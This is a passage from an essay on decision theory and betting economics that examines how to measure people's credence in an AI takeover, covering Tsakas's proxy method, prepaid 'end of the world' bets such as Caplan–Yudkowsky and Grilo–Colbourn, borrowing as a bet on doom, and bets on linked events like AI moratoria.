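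For this procedure, the researcher must assume that only wealth differs between the states and that Ann values it the same way in both. Tsakas objects that people often care about the states themselves, as the wife of the paralysed man does, and that the procedure needs a lot of data. The procedure suits abundance better than takeover, where it is unclear what a dollar would buy and whether Ann could enjoy it.

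### People who can change the outcome, and people with no single credence

Drèze's approach relies on people who can influence the event. Baccelli illustrates it with an archer who bets on his own shots. If a bet pays him 100 dollars for missing, he may miss on purpose. The point at which he starts to do so reveals how he values the two outcomes, even though his bets seem to be even worse evidence of his beliefs than Ann's.

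Suppose he hits the target 80% of the time when he tries and can miss whenever he likes. A hit gives him pride worth 50 dollars, and a miss leaves him so dejected that a dollar is worth half as much to him. If he gets x dollars for a hit and y for a miss, hitting is worth x + 50 to him and missing is worth y / 2. When x is 0, he misses on purpose once y exceeds 100 dollars, and he will then pay nothing to raise the prize for a hit slightly. When x is 10, he misses on purpose once y exceeds 120 dollars. An extra 20 dollars after a miss is therefore worth as much to him as an extra 10 after a hit, so w is 0.5.

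While he is still trying to hit, he will give up 1 dollar of the prize for a hit in return for 8 dollars of the prize for a miss. Without adjusting for w, this trade implies odds of 8 to 1 that he will hit, or a probability of 89%. Adjusting for a w of 0.5 halves the odds to 4 to 1, which gives the correct probability of 80%.

Unlike Ann, the head of a leading AI company may have some influence over whether takeover happens. The method would need to find a payment that made this person indifferent between takeover and no takeover. Such a payment probably doesn't exist. If one did, offering it would be reckless, because it would remove the person's reason to prevent a takeover.

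The choices of people who have a range of credences show a similar turning point. Suppose Ann thinks the chance of takeover is between 10% and 30%, and judges every bet by the credence in that range that makes it look worst. If she would be worse off after takeover than without it, even with her winnings, she uses 30%. If her winnings would make her better off after takeover, she uses 10%. With w at 0.1, her betting price drops from 4.1 cents to 1.1 cents when the two outcomes become equally good. An observer who finds several payments at which the price drops can work out w, as with the archer, and then both ends of her range.

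Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* gives the example of a buyer of health insurance who is so averse to uncertainty that she wants to be equally well off whether or not she is injured. The amount of cover she buys shows which sums of money would make her equally well off in both cases. Mononen proves that, for a broad class of such people, choices determine both beliefs and state-dependent utilities, provided that the person is uncertain about the relative likelihood of any two states that matter to her choices. The paper calls the failure to separate beliefs from utilities under expected utility a "knife-edge case".

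This makes the identification problem look less fundamental but doesn't remove it. Tsakas notes that it persists in some other models outside expected utility. Even for Ann, who has a range of credences, an observer must be able to offer payments that would make her as well off after takeover as without it. If no sum could do that, she would judge every available bet using the 30% credence. Her choices would then match those of someone who follows the standard rule with a credence of 30%, so the rescaling argument would apply again.

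### Choices made under changing information

Jay Lu's 2019 method infers beliefs from how people respond to evidence. Suppose a loan officer approves an application whenever the credit report is good. Good reports go to 90% of the applicants who will repay and to 30% of those who won't. If the officer approves 78% of applicants, and p is the officer's probability that an applicant will repay, then 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.78, so p is 0.8. The calculation doesn't require knowing how much the officer dreads a default, but it does need the 90% and 30% to be right, and it assumes that the officer expects good reports about as often as they arrive.

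Tsakas mentions hiring and medical advice as other natural uses. In all these uses, the same kind of decision recurs many times with fresh evidence, and an observer can count the results. Takeover would happen at most once, so there is no frequency to count. Tsakas's own method also connects the event with a second question, but reverses the roles. The odds of the second question are known in advance, and the researcher asks the person how it relates to the event.

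### Belief identification by proxy

Tsakas returns to the woman whose husband has Guillain-Barré syndrome. Suppose he is in a trial of a promising new drug. The hospital tells her that he had an even chance of receiving the drug or a placebo, but not which one he received. The proxy is whether he received the drug, a side question with known odds whose answer she will not care about once she knows whether he has recovered. A proxy must satisfy four conditions.

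| Condition | How the drug trial meets it |
|---|---|
| She has no stake in the side question once the main event is settled | If she knows whether he has recovered, money is worth the same to her whether he took the drug or the placebo |
| Some answer to the side question leaves her original credence unchanged | If he took the placebo, she thinks he is as likely to recover as she did before she heard of the trial |
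| The side question has objective odds, and she accepts them | The hospital has told her that the odds were 50% |
| The side question bears on the main event | She thinks the drug helps, so his recovery would make it more likely that he took it |

The researcher asks her to report how likely it is that he took the drug if he recovers, and how likely it is if he stays paralysed. A scoring rule pays her for the first report only if he recovers and for the second only if he doesn't. Extra money may be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers, but that multiplies the value of everything she could earn from the first report, whether or not he took the drug, so the honest report is still the most profitable.

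Suppose she reports 0.80 if he recovers and 0.40 if he stays paralysed. If λ is the probability she now gives to his recovery, these reports must average out to the odds that the hospital announced:

0.80λ + 0.40(1 − λ) = 0.50

So λ, her credence in his recovery now that he may have had the drug, is 0.25. The probability that he had the drug and recovers is 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20, which leaves 0.05 for the probability that he had the placebo and recovers. The probability that he had the placebo is 0.50, so her credence in recovery given the placebo is 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.10. By the second condition, this is also her credence in his recovery without any trial.

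Once we know her credence, we can also use her insurance choices to work out how much more she values money if he recovers, which gives the figure of 81.

The rescaling argument doesn't defeat this method, because the hospital's odds link the two states, so only one value of λ fits. An observer could still rescale her credence in recovery without changing any of her bets on his health, but then λ would not be 0.25 and her two reports would not average 0.50.

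Tsakas's theorem generalises this to any finite number of states. If the first three conditions hold, the proxy determines a person's credences exactly when the fourth also holds. With more than two states, the fourth condition requires that no state's report be a weighted mixture of the others. The side question therefore needs at least as many possible answers as there are states. To elicit Ann's credences in takeover, abundance and neither, it would need at least three.

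The researcher can use choices to test only the fourth condition, by checking whether the reports differ. They have to defend the other three by common sense, just as they would the assumption that money is worth the same in every state. Tsakas argues that the three conditions are easier to defend than that assumption, because the researcher can look for a side question that meets them. The drug trial would fail the second condition if the husband knew he was in it and a placebo effect helped him recover. A gene that half of all men carry and that affects only recovery would avoid this problem. The method also works for facts that are already settled, to which Drèze's approach doesn't apply.

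Tsakas reports no experiment, and nobody seems to have published a laboratory test of the method. He lists several difficulties a test would face, including that people have trouble reasoning about events that have not happened and that they often draw weaker conclusions from evidence than they should. If evidence that should multiply the wife's odds by four only doubled them, she would report 0.67 and 0.45, and the calculation would give 15.5% instead of 10%. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, an earlier version of the paper, suggests measuring each person's bias in a separate task, such as guessing which urn a ball came from, and correcting the result for it.

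### A proxy for takeover

There is no clinical trial or gene to use as a proxy for takeover, but Tsakas shows that a researcher can nearly always build a proxy from forecasts. Suppose a researcher asks two hundred AI experts whether takeover will happen by 2040 and mixes their answers with forecasts that a computer program generated at random. The researcher draws one forecast from those that predict takeover, shows it to Ann, and tells her that half of the forecasts in that group came from experts and half from the program. The side question is whether this forecast came from an expert or the program.

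Ann's credence in takeover by 2040 is 20%. She thinks experts are six times as likely to predict takeover if it is coming as if it isn't. An expert's prediction would therefore raise her credence to 60%, and the program's prediction would leave it at 20%. If she reports honestly, she will say there is a 75% chance that the forecast came from an expert if takeover happens and a 33% chance if it doesn't. Ben and Cara have the same opinion of the experts.

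| Person | Credence in takeover | Report if takeover happens | Report if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20% | 75% | 33% |
| Ben | 2.4% | 84% | 47% |
| Cara | 50% | 63% | 22% |

Ann, Ben and Cara agree about every bet on takeover, but here they give different answers. Ben thinks takeover so unlikely that an expert's warning would multiply his credence more than fivefold, so if takeover happened he would strongly suspect that the forecast was an expert's. Cara's credence is already too high to double, so takeover would raise her suspicion less. The researcher recovers Ann's credence in the same way as the wife's. Ann's reports average 50% if λ is 0.4, so her credence is 0.4 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 20%. The researcher does not need to know what Ann thinks of the experts, since that also follows from her reports.

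The condition that Ann has no stake in the side question is plausible if she has no connection with the experts. It would fail for a member of the panel, who might care a great deal about having been right. It could also fail if experts foresee some kinds of takeover better than others and money would be worth more after the kinds they foresee better.

If the forecast came from the program, Ann's credence should not change. She does learn that at least one expert predicted takeover, but with two hundred on the panel she was already almost sure of that. The researcher should not tell her how many random forecasts there were, because she could then work out how many experts predicted takeover.

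The 50% share of experts has to be set among the forecasts that predict takeover, as it is in the design above. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* compares two designs for a medical version of the problem. In the faulty one, applied here to takeover, half of all the forecasters are experts, and the researcher draws a forecast and then reveals that it predicts takeover. Suppose experts predict takeover in 60% of the cases where it is coming and 10% of the cases where it isn't, while the program predicts it half the time. Ann then expects an expert to predict takeover 20% of the time, so she would put the chance that this forecast came from an expert at 29%, while Cara would put it at 41%. These odds depend on the credence that the researcher wants to discover, so they can't serve as known odds.

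The two reports must also differ. Someone who thinks that experts know nothing about takeover would report 50% both times, and the method would give no answer. It works almost as poorly for someone with a low opinion of experts. If Ann thought them only 1.2 times as likely to predict takeover when it is coming, her honest reports would be about 54% and 49%. If she rounded these to 55% and 50%, her credence would come out as zero, and if she said 55% and 45%, it would come out as 45%. Rounding does little harm when she trusts the experts more, since reports of 75% and 35% give 19%. Many people doubt that anyone can forecast takeover, so this may be the method's greatest practical weakness.

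Finally, Ann needs a reason to report honestly for the case in which takeover happens. Under a quadratic rule that pays up to 100 dollars, an honest 75% earns her 6.25 dollars more on average after takeover than a careless 50%. That difference is worth 62.5 cents to her if w is 0.1 and about 0.6 cents if w is 0.001. Honesty is still her best policy, but a smaller w gives her less reason to think hard about the question unless the researcher raises the payments. Doubt about whether the researcher would pay after a takeover has a similar effect, because it reduces the expected value of all her possible payments in the same proportion.

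### When nothing paid has any worth

If w is exactly zero, the 6.25 dollars are worth nothing, and neither is any other difference in payment between reports. Ann could report 75%, 10% or a random number and do equally well. The other methods fail here too. Raising the stakes doesn't help, because even an enormous prize has no value. Karni and Schmeidler's *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), which generalises their method of imagined lotteries, establishes a unique probability only among the states in which some prizes are better than others. Mononen's theorem has the same restriction, and Tsakas confines his conditions to states on which a person would stake something.

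Ann would still be paid for her other report, the 33% for the case in which takeover does not happen, but that number alone is not enough to determine her credence in takeover. It is consistent with a credence of 20% if she thinks experts are six times as likely to predict takeover when it is coming as when it is not, 50% if she thinks they are three times as likely, and 10% if she thinks they are eleven times as likely.

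A mixture of extinction and survival can cause a less obvious error. Suppose half of Ann's 20% is for extinction and half is for a takeover with survivors, after which money keeps some worth. Only survivors can collect, so she will choose her report with the second case in mind. If she thinks experts foresee both outcomes equally well, the method still gives the correct total of 20%.

Suppose Ann thinks experts are nine times as likely to predict takeover when extinction is coming as when no takeover is, but only three times as likely when takeover would leave survivors. She then reports 60% and 33%, and the method gives 50%. If the two multiples are swapped, she reports 82% and 33%, and the method gives 12.5%. To correct these figures, the researcher would need to know how well Ann thinks experts can foresee extinction. She could never collect a payment in a world where extinction happens,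 so the researcher would have to ask her without offering one.

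## The case for bets in which the doubter pays first

Nobody can pay Ann after an extinction, so a prepaid bet pays her beforehand. The person who doubts that the event will happen hands over money now, and the person who expects it repays a larger sum if it has not happened by a set date. Ann receives her money while a dollar has its usual worth and repays only if there is no takeover, so the worth of a dollar after a takeover no longer affects her decision. The method therefore works even when w is zero.

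Suppose a doubter offers Ann, Ben and Cara 100 dollars each today and asks for the most each would agree to repay in ten years, after inflation, if there has been no takeover. All three value 100 dollars now the same as 122 dollars then, a real interest rate of 2% a year. Ann thinks there is an 80% chance that she will have to repay, so she will promise up to 122 / 0.8 = 152 dollars. Ben will promise 125 and Cara 244. They agree about every bet that pays out after a takeover, but their answers to this one question about a prepaid bet differ.

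The economist Garett Jones (Econlib, 2012) called such a contract an "uninsurance policy" because the seller collects the premium first and pays out only if things turn out fine. In a 2022 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Caplan said many people believe nobody can bet on the end of the world, "but it's super easy".

### Three bets on extinction

At least three such bets about AI are public. The last column of the table gives the interest rate, above inflation, at which an ordinary loan would cost the same as the bet.

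| Bet | Paid at the start | Repayment, adjusted for inflation | Due | Equivalent yearly interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | 100 dollars | 200 dollars | 1 January 2030 | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | 10,000 euros | 20,000 euros | January 2028 | 21% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | 250 dollars | 500 dollars | 1 January 2030 | At least 19% |

Caplan published the 2017 contract in full. Yudkowsky wins only if AI outside human control has ended the world, and he loses if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth. Caplan told 80,000 Hours that Yudkowsky insisted on not counting people hiding in mine shafts. Yudkowsky also loses if someone deliberately uses an AI under their own control to end the world. If he dies first, his main heir takes on the debt, but only if that heir inherits more than 200 dollars from him. Caplan would have offered the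 same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he could not collect in any of those cases.

For nine years nobody else took Caplan's offer. Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that Greg Colbourn then accepted the same terms, but for a larger sum and a much shorter period. Caplan argues that pessimists should like the bet more now than in 2017, because AI has developed faster than most people expected.

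*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes the largest of the three bets. Vasco Grilo paid the 10,000 euros to PauseAI, a group Colbourn supports that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must send 20,000 euros, adjusted for US consumer price inflation since April 2024, to Grilo or an organisation of his choice. Colbourn had said that human-level AI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. Grilo puts the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million.

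These contracts are about extinction or something close to it. If AI took over and left people living on the surface, Yudkowsky would owe Caplan 200 dollars, so the bet is not direct evidence of how likely anyone thinks that kind of takeover is.

### When the pessimist gains

Let T be the number of years until repayment and k the multiple that the pessimist must repay, which is 2 in all three bets. Let r be the interest rate, after inflation, at which she would exchange money now for money later if she were sure that doom would not happen. A natural guide to r is the rate she pays on her debts or earns on her savings. Let s be the chance that she will have to repay.

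A dollar now is worth (1 + r)ᵀ dollars at the end of the bet. In return she expects to repay s × k dollars on average. She gains if

s < (1 + r)ᵀ / k

If only doom can release her from the debt, s is 1 minus her credence in doom, so she gains only if that credence is above 1 − (1 + r)ᵀ / k. In the 2017 bet, T is 13 and k is 2. At a real rate of 1%, (1.01)¹³ / 2 is 0.569, so Yudkowsky gains only if his credence in doom by 2030 is above 43%. At a real rate of 5%, (1.05)¹³ / 2 is 0.943, and a credence of 6% is enough.

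| Real interest rate | 2017 bet (13 years) | 2024 bet (3.67 years) | 2026 bet (about 4 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43% | 48% | 48% |
| 3% | 27% | 44% | 44% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% | 39% |
| 10% | Any credence | 29% | 27% |

For someone who would otherwise borrow at more than 5.5%, the 2017 bet is attractive even if they think doom is impossible, because it is a cheap loan. Caplan said he was mainly betting on that same 5.5%. He acknowledged in the 80,000 Hours interview that because he had paid in advance, the implicit interest made the bet "not as good as it seems".

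With a prepaid bet, an observer therefore needs to know the pessimist's impatience instead of the worth of money after doom. Ann would promise 152 dollars in ten years, but so would Ben if his interest rate were 4% instead of 2%. This is still usually an improvement, because an observer can estimate Ben's interest rate from his savings and debts. That estimate is unlikely to be wrong by more than a few percentage points, while nobody has comparable evidence about the worth of a dollar after a takeover.

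Impatience also matters less when the period is short. Raising the rate from 1% to 5% lowers the required credence by 37 percentage points in the 2017 bet but by only 9 in the 2026 one. In *The economics of faith* (2016), Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues studied a group whose members expected the world to end on 21 May 2011, and varied prizes payable before and after that date. Interest over a few weeks is negligible, so impatience cannot explain why a member would prefer 10 dollars just before the date to 100 just after it. But few people who fear an AI takeover will name a day, or even a year.

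Accepting a bet gives only a lower limit for the pessimist's credence, and refusing it gives only an upper limit. Finding the credence itself would require raising the repayment until the pessimist refused, and no one did this with these bettors.

The same arithmetic applies to the doubter, who gains if his chance of being repaid is above (1 + r)ᵀ / k. Grilo assumed that he would otherwise earn 5% a year on shares, turning each euro into 1.20 over 3.67 years. The bet promised 2 euros for each one he paid, so he needed a 60% chance of repayment to break even. He thought extinction so unlikely that practically all his doubt was about whether Colbourn would pay. He expected to receive about 90% of the money.

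### When survival makes repayment cheap

So far we have assumed that a dollar will have its usual value when the bet is repaid. But people who think AI might kill everyone often think that, if it doesn't, it might make people very rich, and someone who expects to be rich minds a debt less.

Let m be the average worth of a dollar to the pessimist across the worlds in which she has to repay. Her condition becomes

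s × m < (1 + r)ᵀ / k

Suppose she thinks that if there is no doom by 2030, there is a 40% chance of abundance, in which a dollar would be worth a tenth as much to her. Then m is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. At a real rate of 1%, she accepts the 2017 bet if s is below 0.569 / 0.64 = 0.889, so the credence in doom she needs falls from 43% to about 11%. If she put the chance of abundance at 50%, m would be 0.55 and she would accept even if she thought doom impossible. An observer who ignored abundance would wrongly infer from her acceptance that her credence in doom was above 43%.

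A takeover with survivors could have the opposite effect. If a tenth of the worlds in which she had to repay were harsh ones where a dollar was worth five times as much to her, m would be 1.4 and the required credence would rise to 59%.

Colbourn's circumstances show how this can happen without abundance. He told readers of Grilo's post that he invests in start-ups and cryptocurrency, and that he expected to more than double his capital over the period if humanity survived. Someone with that expectation has a real interest rate above 21%, so he could accept the bet even if he had no fear of AI.

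A reader of Caplan described an older prepaid bet for which the worth of money matters even more. In 2008 the reader paid Yudkowsky 10 dollars, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back 1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates superintelligent AI that is not aligned with human values and the world is not destroyed. The payout of 100 times the stake is weaker evidence that Yudkowsky thought this unlikely than it looks, because he would have to pay only in a world that had survived the arrival of superintelligence, where a dollar might be worth much less to him. Over thirty years, assuming a dollar kept its worth to him, he would gain only if he put the chance of having to pay below 1.3% at a real interest rate of 1%, or below 4.3% at 5%. If a dollar were worth a tenth as much to him in that world, the limits would rise to 13% and 43%. Adjusting for inflation does not help, because it compensates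 for rising prices but not for money mattering less to a person who has become rich.

Abundance also affects the doubter. If Caplan expected a dollar in 2030 to be worth 0.64 on average, his 200 dollars would be worth 128 to him. That is more than the 114 he would need at a real rate of 1%, but less than the 189 he would need at 5%.

### How much use is the money before doom?

Caplan says that if the pessimist is right, she has "extra spending money during the Last Days". Critics object that this money may be worth little to her, because she may already have enough for anything she wants to do in a few years, or the catastrophe may come soon after she is paid.

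A dollar she receives now may do less for her than a dollar she gives up later, when she might be retired or ill. If the prepaid money is worth 0.8 to her instead of 1, the credence she needs for the 2017 bet at a rate of 1% rises from 43% to 54%. The effect grows with the stake, because a person can easily spend 100 dollars but will struggle to find good uses for 100,000 in a single year. A pessimist may therefore refuse the bet because she has nothing she wants to buy.

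This objection is weaker than the one to ordinary bets, because money keeps most of its usual value for someone with a few years of ordinary life in which to spend it. An observer can also ask the pessimist to choose between money now and money in five years, both payable whatever happens, although her answer will again depend partly on how likely she thinks doom is.

People who want to prevent doom may have the opposite problem, since they think money is exceptionally useful now. Colbourn said that a sum given to PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than twice that sum in 2028. If so, he gained from a bet with a repayment multiple of 2 whatever his credence in doom, because the donation was worth more than the repayment even if he was certain to have to repay. His acceptance is good evidence that he takes the danger seriously, since otherwise he would not value the donation so highly, but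 it does not show how likely he thinks doom is.

### Default and collateral

Jones thought the pessimist's main difficulty would be convincing the other party that she would repay. *Betting on bad futures*, a 2012 discussion of his proposal on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of Alice, who believes the world will end in a year, and Bob, who doesn't. One reader argued that Bob will not lend to Alice because she will have spent all her money by the predicted date and be unable to repay. Another replied that she could still work to pay off the debt, though she might declare bankruptcy instead. A third thought that believing the world will end next year is itself evidence that a person can't be trusted with a loan.

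The possibility of default also makes the pessimist's choice a less reliable guide to her beliefs. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that she will escape repayment for some reason other than doom, she needs a credence in doom of only 19%, instead of 43%, to accept the 2017 bet at a rate of 1%. Even if she doesn't intend to cheat, she may expect to die before the date and not care what her heirs owe, or expect both sides to forget. One reader of Caplan thought that whether the two men or their estates would remember and bother to settle in 2030 mattered more to the bet's value than whether the world would end.

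Doubters can protect themselves by asking for a larger repayment or for collateral, which is property they may keep if the pessimist does not repay. Jones guessed that someone who borrowed a dollar for twelve years would need to promise 2 dollars with collateral and perhaps 4 without it. At a real interest rate of 1%, promising 2 dollars makes sense for a pessimist whose credence in the event is above 44%, and promising 4 makes sense only for one whose credence is above 72%.

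Collateral has a serious drawback. If Colbourn had locked up 20,000 euros in cash to guarantee his debt, he would have received 10,000 now but lost the use of 20,000 until 2028. If doom came before then, he would have had 10,000 less to spend than without the bet. Yudkowsky raised this point with him on X, and one reader of Grilo's post concluded that Colbourn would do better to donate his own money instead of betting.

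Colbourn replied that he would get the collateral back if he repaid, and that he intended to keep about half his money for the long term anyway, since he thought there was roughly an even chance of surviving the next five years. This is a good answer for him, because locking up savings he would not have touched costs him little. It would not be a good answer for somebody who was 95% sure of doom, who would have little reason to keep any savings, so cash collateral deters the people whose beliefs are most extreme.

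A house makes better collateral because the owner can keep living in it. The writer Gwern pointed out in reply to Jones that someone who mortgages her home has both the house and the money until the world ends. Colbourn considered using a house that he rents out, but had heard that a court would probably not enforce the contract. A third party could hold the stakes, but that would tie up his funds, and an automatic contract in cryptocurrency would require him to deposit far more than he owed in case the currency's price fell. In the end, Grilo relied on what he knew of Colbourn and on Colbourn's wish to do good. Partly because of these difficulties, some pessimists would rather bet on events, such as new AI laws, that would be settled while money is still useful.

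### Publicity and jokes

Yudkowsky explained in a comment to Caplan how their bet came about. In 2016 he had lost several thousand dollars on each of two bets, that the AI system AlphaGo would not beat the Go champion Lee Sedol and that Donald Trump would not become president, while Caplan had won every public bet he had made. Yudkowsky joked that he could exploit this pattern by betting Caplan that AI would destroy the world, and he warned that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance". Five years later Caplan told 80,000 Hours that Yudkowsky was "quite confident" that this would happen by 2030. Yudkowsky may have been, but the bet does not show it. Even if he had not been joking, the bet would be consistent with a credence of 7% in someone with a real interest rate of 5%.

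Colbourn mainly wanted to show how seriously he takes the danger. He told readers of Grilo's post that a smaller bet would not have had the same impact, and that he would have preferred an opponent who dismissed the whole problem. According to Grilo, Colbourn's median date for extinction was a little after January 2028. On the simplest calculation, he therefore expected a slight loss, because he received 10,000 euros and had just over an even chance of having to pay 20,000. One reader thought it slightly bad to present a bet as a disagreement about facts when the bettor hopes publicity will make up for a financial loss. Colbourn replied that, because of his investments, he did not expect a loss.

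A pessimist who wants publicity will accept worse terms than her credence justifies, so her bet makes her look more pessimistic than she is. Fear of ridicule and dislike of gambling have the opposite effect. Offering many people the same bets privately, with varied repayments, would reduce the effect of publicity and show where each person stops accepting, but it would cost much more than 250 dollars.

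### Should sincere pessimists borrow heavily?

When Caplan announced the 2017 bet, the economist Scott Sumner commented that it was simply a loan, apart from its value as public debate, because the end of the world would cancel a mortgage too. Robin Hanson, another economist, had similarly argued that contracts Yudkowsky proposed earlier would only reproduce interest rates. In the LessWrong discussion, Yudkowsky admitted that he should have conceded the point at once.

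The break-even rule compares a prepaid bet with doing nothing, but a pessimist may also be able to borrow from a bank. If doom comes she repays neither the bank nor the doubter, so the two differ only in what she owes if she survives. She should choose whichever costs less, whatever her credence in doom. One reader of Grilo's post argued that Colbourn could have borrowed 10,000 for four years and repaid about 15,000, instead of 20,000 under the bet. Colbourn answered that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow only against his cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest, which might rise above 15%. Grilo advised borrowing from banks until a further loan would cost as much as a bet, and then using both.

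If taking out a loan is a bet on doom, people's debts might show what they believe. Caplan writes that he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and that pessimists who took their own view seriously "obviously would so borrow". Whether he is right depends on how pessimistic they are.

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who thinks there is a greater than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade. A risk of exactly 10%, spread evenly over the ten years, lowers the effective interest rate on a loan by about one percentage point. A 6% loan would cost someone with this belief as much as a 4.9% loan would cost someone with no fear of doom. That might be a reason to repay a mortgage more slowly, but not to borrow massively. The bet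 that Colbourn accepted in 2026 would benefit someone who fears doom only if they put the chance of doom by 2030 at around 40% or were very impatient.

Somebody who expects doom soon has much more reason to borrow, though even then there are limits. Suppose that a woman has 160,000 dollars to spend over the next four years and the same again over the four years after that. She can borrow at a real rate of 5% and will repay out of the second sum if there is no doom by then. If utility grows with the logarithm of spending, as Bernoulli proposed, her best choices are these:

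| Credence in doom within four years | Amount borrowed | Left for the following four years if she survives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Nothing | 160,000 dollars |
| 50% | 34,000 dollars | 118,000 dollars |
| 90% | 105,000 dollars | 32,000 dollars |

She borrows nothing unless her credence is above about 18%. At 50% she borrows less than one year's spending, because each extra dollar now is worth less to her and the debt would hurt if she survived. Her behaviour matches Caplan's description only at 90%. His argument therefore has some force against a person who says doom within a few years is nearly certain but keeps saving for retirement, and little against the much larger group who think doom is fairly unlikely but far too likely to ignore.

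A person's heavy debts would not show that she feared doom, because she would also borrow more if she expected abundance to make her rich. The same expectation would make a prepaid bet more attractive to her.

Even a pessimist who is nearly certain may not be able to borrow much. Lenders want income or property as security, and a person who has property could sell it and spend the proceeds instead. One reader of Grilo's post suggested borrowing against investments by selling them, spending half the proceeds, and reinvesting the other half along with borrowed money. Colbourn answered that he had not heard of anyone doing this, and that the lender could demand its money back if prices fell by half. A reader of Jones wondered why survivalists, who prepare for the collapse of society, do not take out large mortgages on remote land. He suggested that they might be hedging in case they are wrong,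 but they may also have trouble finding a willing bank.

Some pessimists would also feel obliged to repay. One reader argued that a person who expected doom within four years might rationally spend the money and worry about repaying it later. Colbourn replied that this kind of attitude, of burning common goods for short-term gain, had created the danger from AI in the first place.

Colbourn is a partial counterexample to Caplan's claim. He had offered to accept as much as 250,000 dollars on terms like those of his bet with Grilo, and said that in the worst case he could sell a house to repay it. He got far less because he could not find a good way to guarantee that he would repay.

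## The case for betting on earlier or linked events

A pessimist can avoid the debt that comes with a prepaid bet by betting on something that settles while money is still useful to her, such as a new law, a test result or a growth figure. The price will then be much closer to her real credence than the price of a bet on takeover would be. But it reflects her credence in the law or the test result, and inferring her credence in takeover from that requires knowing other beliefs that the bet does not reveal.

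### Money before a point of no return

A researcher who saw about a 50% chance that humanity would pass a "point of no return" on AI by 2030 once asked readers of LessWrong how to bet on this. Money was useful to the researcher only before that point, and even then small sums would not have helped much, because the researcher needed knowledge and help instead. The researcher therefore suggested a swap in which people who expected AI later would act for five years as if the researcher's dates were right, and the researcher would then act as if theirs were. This is a prepaid bet in labour, and it would be even harder to enforce than one in money.

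One reader suggested betting that market odds would change before the event happened. Fox, in *Bets on an Extreme Future*, proposed betting on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and know more. Suppose a contract pays Ann one cent in 2028 for every percentage point of probability that a market then gives to takeover by 2040. She would be paid while a dollar still had its usual value. But traders in 2028 would be buying contracts that pay after a takeover, so if they resembled Ann, the market would give takeover about 2.4%, and she would pay about 2.4 cents for her contract. The contract would work better if it tracked forecasts that nobody had a reason to distort, though it would then reveal what Ann expects the forecasters to think.

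### Betting on protective laws

Simon Lermen proposed on the same forum that pessimists should bet on protective policies, such as a federal moratorium on data centres before 2030 or an agreement on frontier AI between the United States and China. A pessimist who bets on the moratorium loses money if it fails, when she expects to die sooner, and wins money if it passes, when she expects to have longer to enjoy it. The person taking the other side only needs an opinion on whether the policy will happen, not on doom.

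Suppose Ann thinks the moratorium has a 25% chance of passing. She puts the chance of takeover at 5% with a moratorium and 25% without one, or 20% overall. Suppose also that takeover, if it happens, comes before the contract pays, so that w is 0.1. The price formula for several states then applies to the four combinations of moratorium or no moratorium and takeover or no takeover.

| State | Credence | w | Credence × w |
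|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, no takeover | 23.75% | 1 | 0.2375 |
| Moratorium, takeover | 1.25% | 0.1 | 0.00125 |
| No moratorium, no takeover | 56.25% | 1 | 0.5625 |
| No moratorium, takeover | 18.75% | 0.1 | 0.01875 |

Her price for the moratorium contract is the sum of the first two products divided by the sum of all four, or 0.23875 / 0.82, which is about 29 cents. This price is the worth-weighted chance of a moratorium, which is slightly higher than her credence of 25%. If takeover came some years after the contract settled and she could use half the value of her winnings first, w would be 0.5 and her price would be 27 cents. Both distortions are small compared with the one that turned a credence of 20% into a price of 2.4 cents.

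Lermen called this willingness to pay more than other people an edge, though it is not an edge in dollars. If Ann pays 27 cents for a contract with a 25% chance of paying a dollar, she loses 2 cents on average. She benefits only because she tends to win when money is useful to her.

The argument also depends on money being worth more after the policy passes. One reader replied that its worth might follow an inverted U. Money could do little if excellent policies passed, or if nothing came close to passing and everyone was doomed. It would matter most in between, where decent policies passed or narrowly failed and more work remained. This reader meant money for preventing disaster, whereas Lermen meant money to live on. But the value of money to live on could follow the same pattern, since good policy might lead to safe superintelligence and abundance, as another reader pointed out. If half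 of Ann's cases of "moratorium, no takeover" were abundant worlds where a dollar was worth a tenth as much, her price would fall to about 18 cents, below her credence. An observer could not tell whether her price was above or below her credence without knowing which kind of success she had in mind.

Another reader objected that a 100-dollar bet on a moratorium offers a 100-dollar bounty to anyone who can block it, and ties up money that the pessimist could have spent on campaigning. A hundred dollars will not sway Congress, so the bounty matters only if pessimists bet on a large scale. Their bets would then also raise the market price and mislead people who read it as a forecast of whether the moratorium will become law.

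### From the moratorium to takeover

To get from a credence in the moratorium to a credence in takeover, we need the chance of takeover with and without it:

credence in takeover = (chance with L × credence in L) + (chance without L × credence in not-L)

where L is the linked event. For Ann this is 0.05 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 20%. The price of the moratorium contract gives at most the credence in L. The table shows how much the answer depends on the other two numbers when the credence in L is 25% throughout.

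| Chance of takeover with a moratorium | Chance without one | Credence in takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 20% (Ann) |
| 15% | 25% | 22.5% |
| 5% | 35% | 27.5% |
| 0.6% | 3% | 2.4% (Ben) |
| 20% | 60% | 50% (Cara) |

A ten-percentage-point error in the chance of takeover without a moratorium moves Ann's answer by 7.5 points, while the same error in her credence in the moratorium, which is the part the bet measures, moves it by only 2 points.

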